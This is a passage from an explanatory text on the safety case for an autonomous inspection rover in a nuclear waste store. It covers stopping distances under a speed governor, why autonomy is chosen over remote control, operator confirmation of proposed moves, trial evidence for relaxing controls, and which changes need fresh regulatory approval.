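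For the governor, the speed limit does most of the work. At 2 m/s, the rover in the earlier example needed 2.4 m to stop. At 1 m/s, with the same brakes and reaction time, it needs

$$0.2 \times 1 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.7 \text{ m}$$

The lidar in that example was guaranteed to detect a person lying on the floor only within 2 m. The faster rover would have hit the person, while the slower one would have stopped with more than a metre to spare. Each round takes up to twice as long at the lower speed, but the delay hardly matters because the drums have been there for years.

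The claim for the whole rover is the hardest to support, since the operator has to compare the rover with every alternative. Human inspectors are probably better at noticing odd things but receive a radiation dose. The strongest alternative is a remote-controlled rover, which keeps people out of the store and doesn't need a decision layer, so the file would be much shorter. The operator would have to justify autonomy, perhaps by arguing that the radio link is unreliable behind thick concrete, or that people who watch drums on a screen all day stop paying attention. If neither is true in this store, ONR would have good reason to question the need for an autonomous robot.

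At first, an operator would confirm each move, which is close to Adelard's "limited control". This is less demanding than emergency supervision because the rover waits at each waypoint while the operator checks the radiation reading and the rule behind the proposed move. Nobody has to react within seconds, and ONR's draft principles advise against relying on people to act quickly. But an operator who has confirmed 500 correct moves may confirm the next one without checking. The trial should include some deliberately wrong proposals to measure how often this happens.

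ONR accepts that operators may relax strict early controls once experience shows that they are unnecessary. Specific results show this better than the length of the trial does. After 1,000 hours without an accident, the operator can be 95% confident only that accidents happen less than once in about 330 hours. If the supervisor has overruled none of the rover's 5,000 proposals, caught nearly all the wrong ones planted as a test, and found that the rover always stops when a reading is missing, there is a good case for letting it choose its own next waypoint. Those results wouldn't justify letting people into the aisles while it drives, because the governor's claim doesn't cover a worker who walks towards it.

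The operator should keep the image and the classifier's output for each drum until somebody has inspected that drum by other means. Engineers can then tell whether the classifier missed a cut in the image or the rover never had the cut in view.

Finally, the file should list which changes require a new approval. ONR doesn't think every change calls for a complete revalidation, but it wants operators to assess what each one affects. If the operator lowers a radiation limit, it can rerun the model checker without retesting the classifier. If it adds a thirteenth waypoint, it needs a new proof and has to check the lighting there. If the developer retrains the classifier, the old test result no longer counts, even if only a few hundred images are new. New brakes or a heavier battery change the stopping distance, so the governor's proof needs new numbers. If the operator moves the rover to another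 store, it has to reassess the whole file, starting with whether people walk there.
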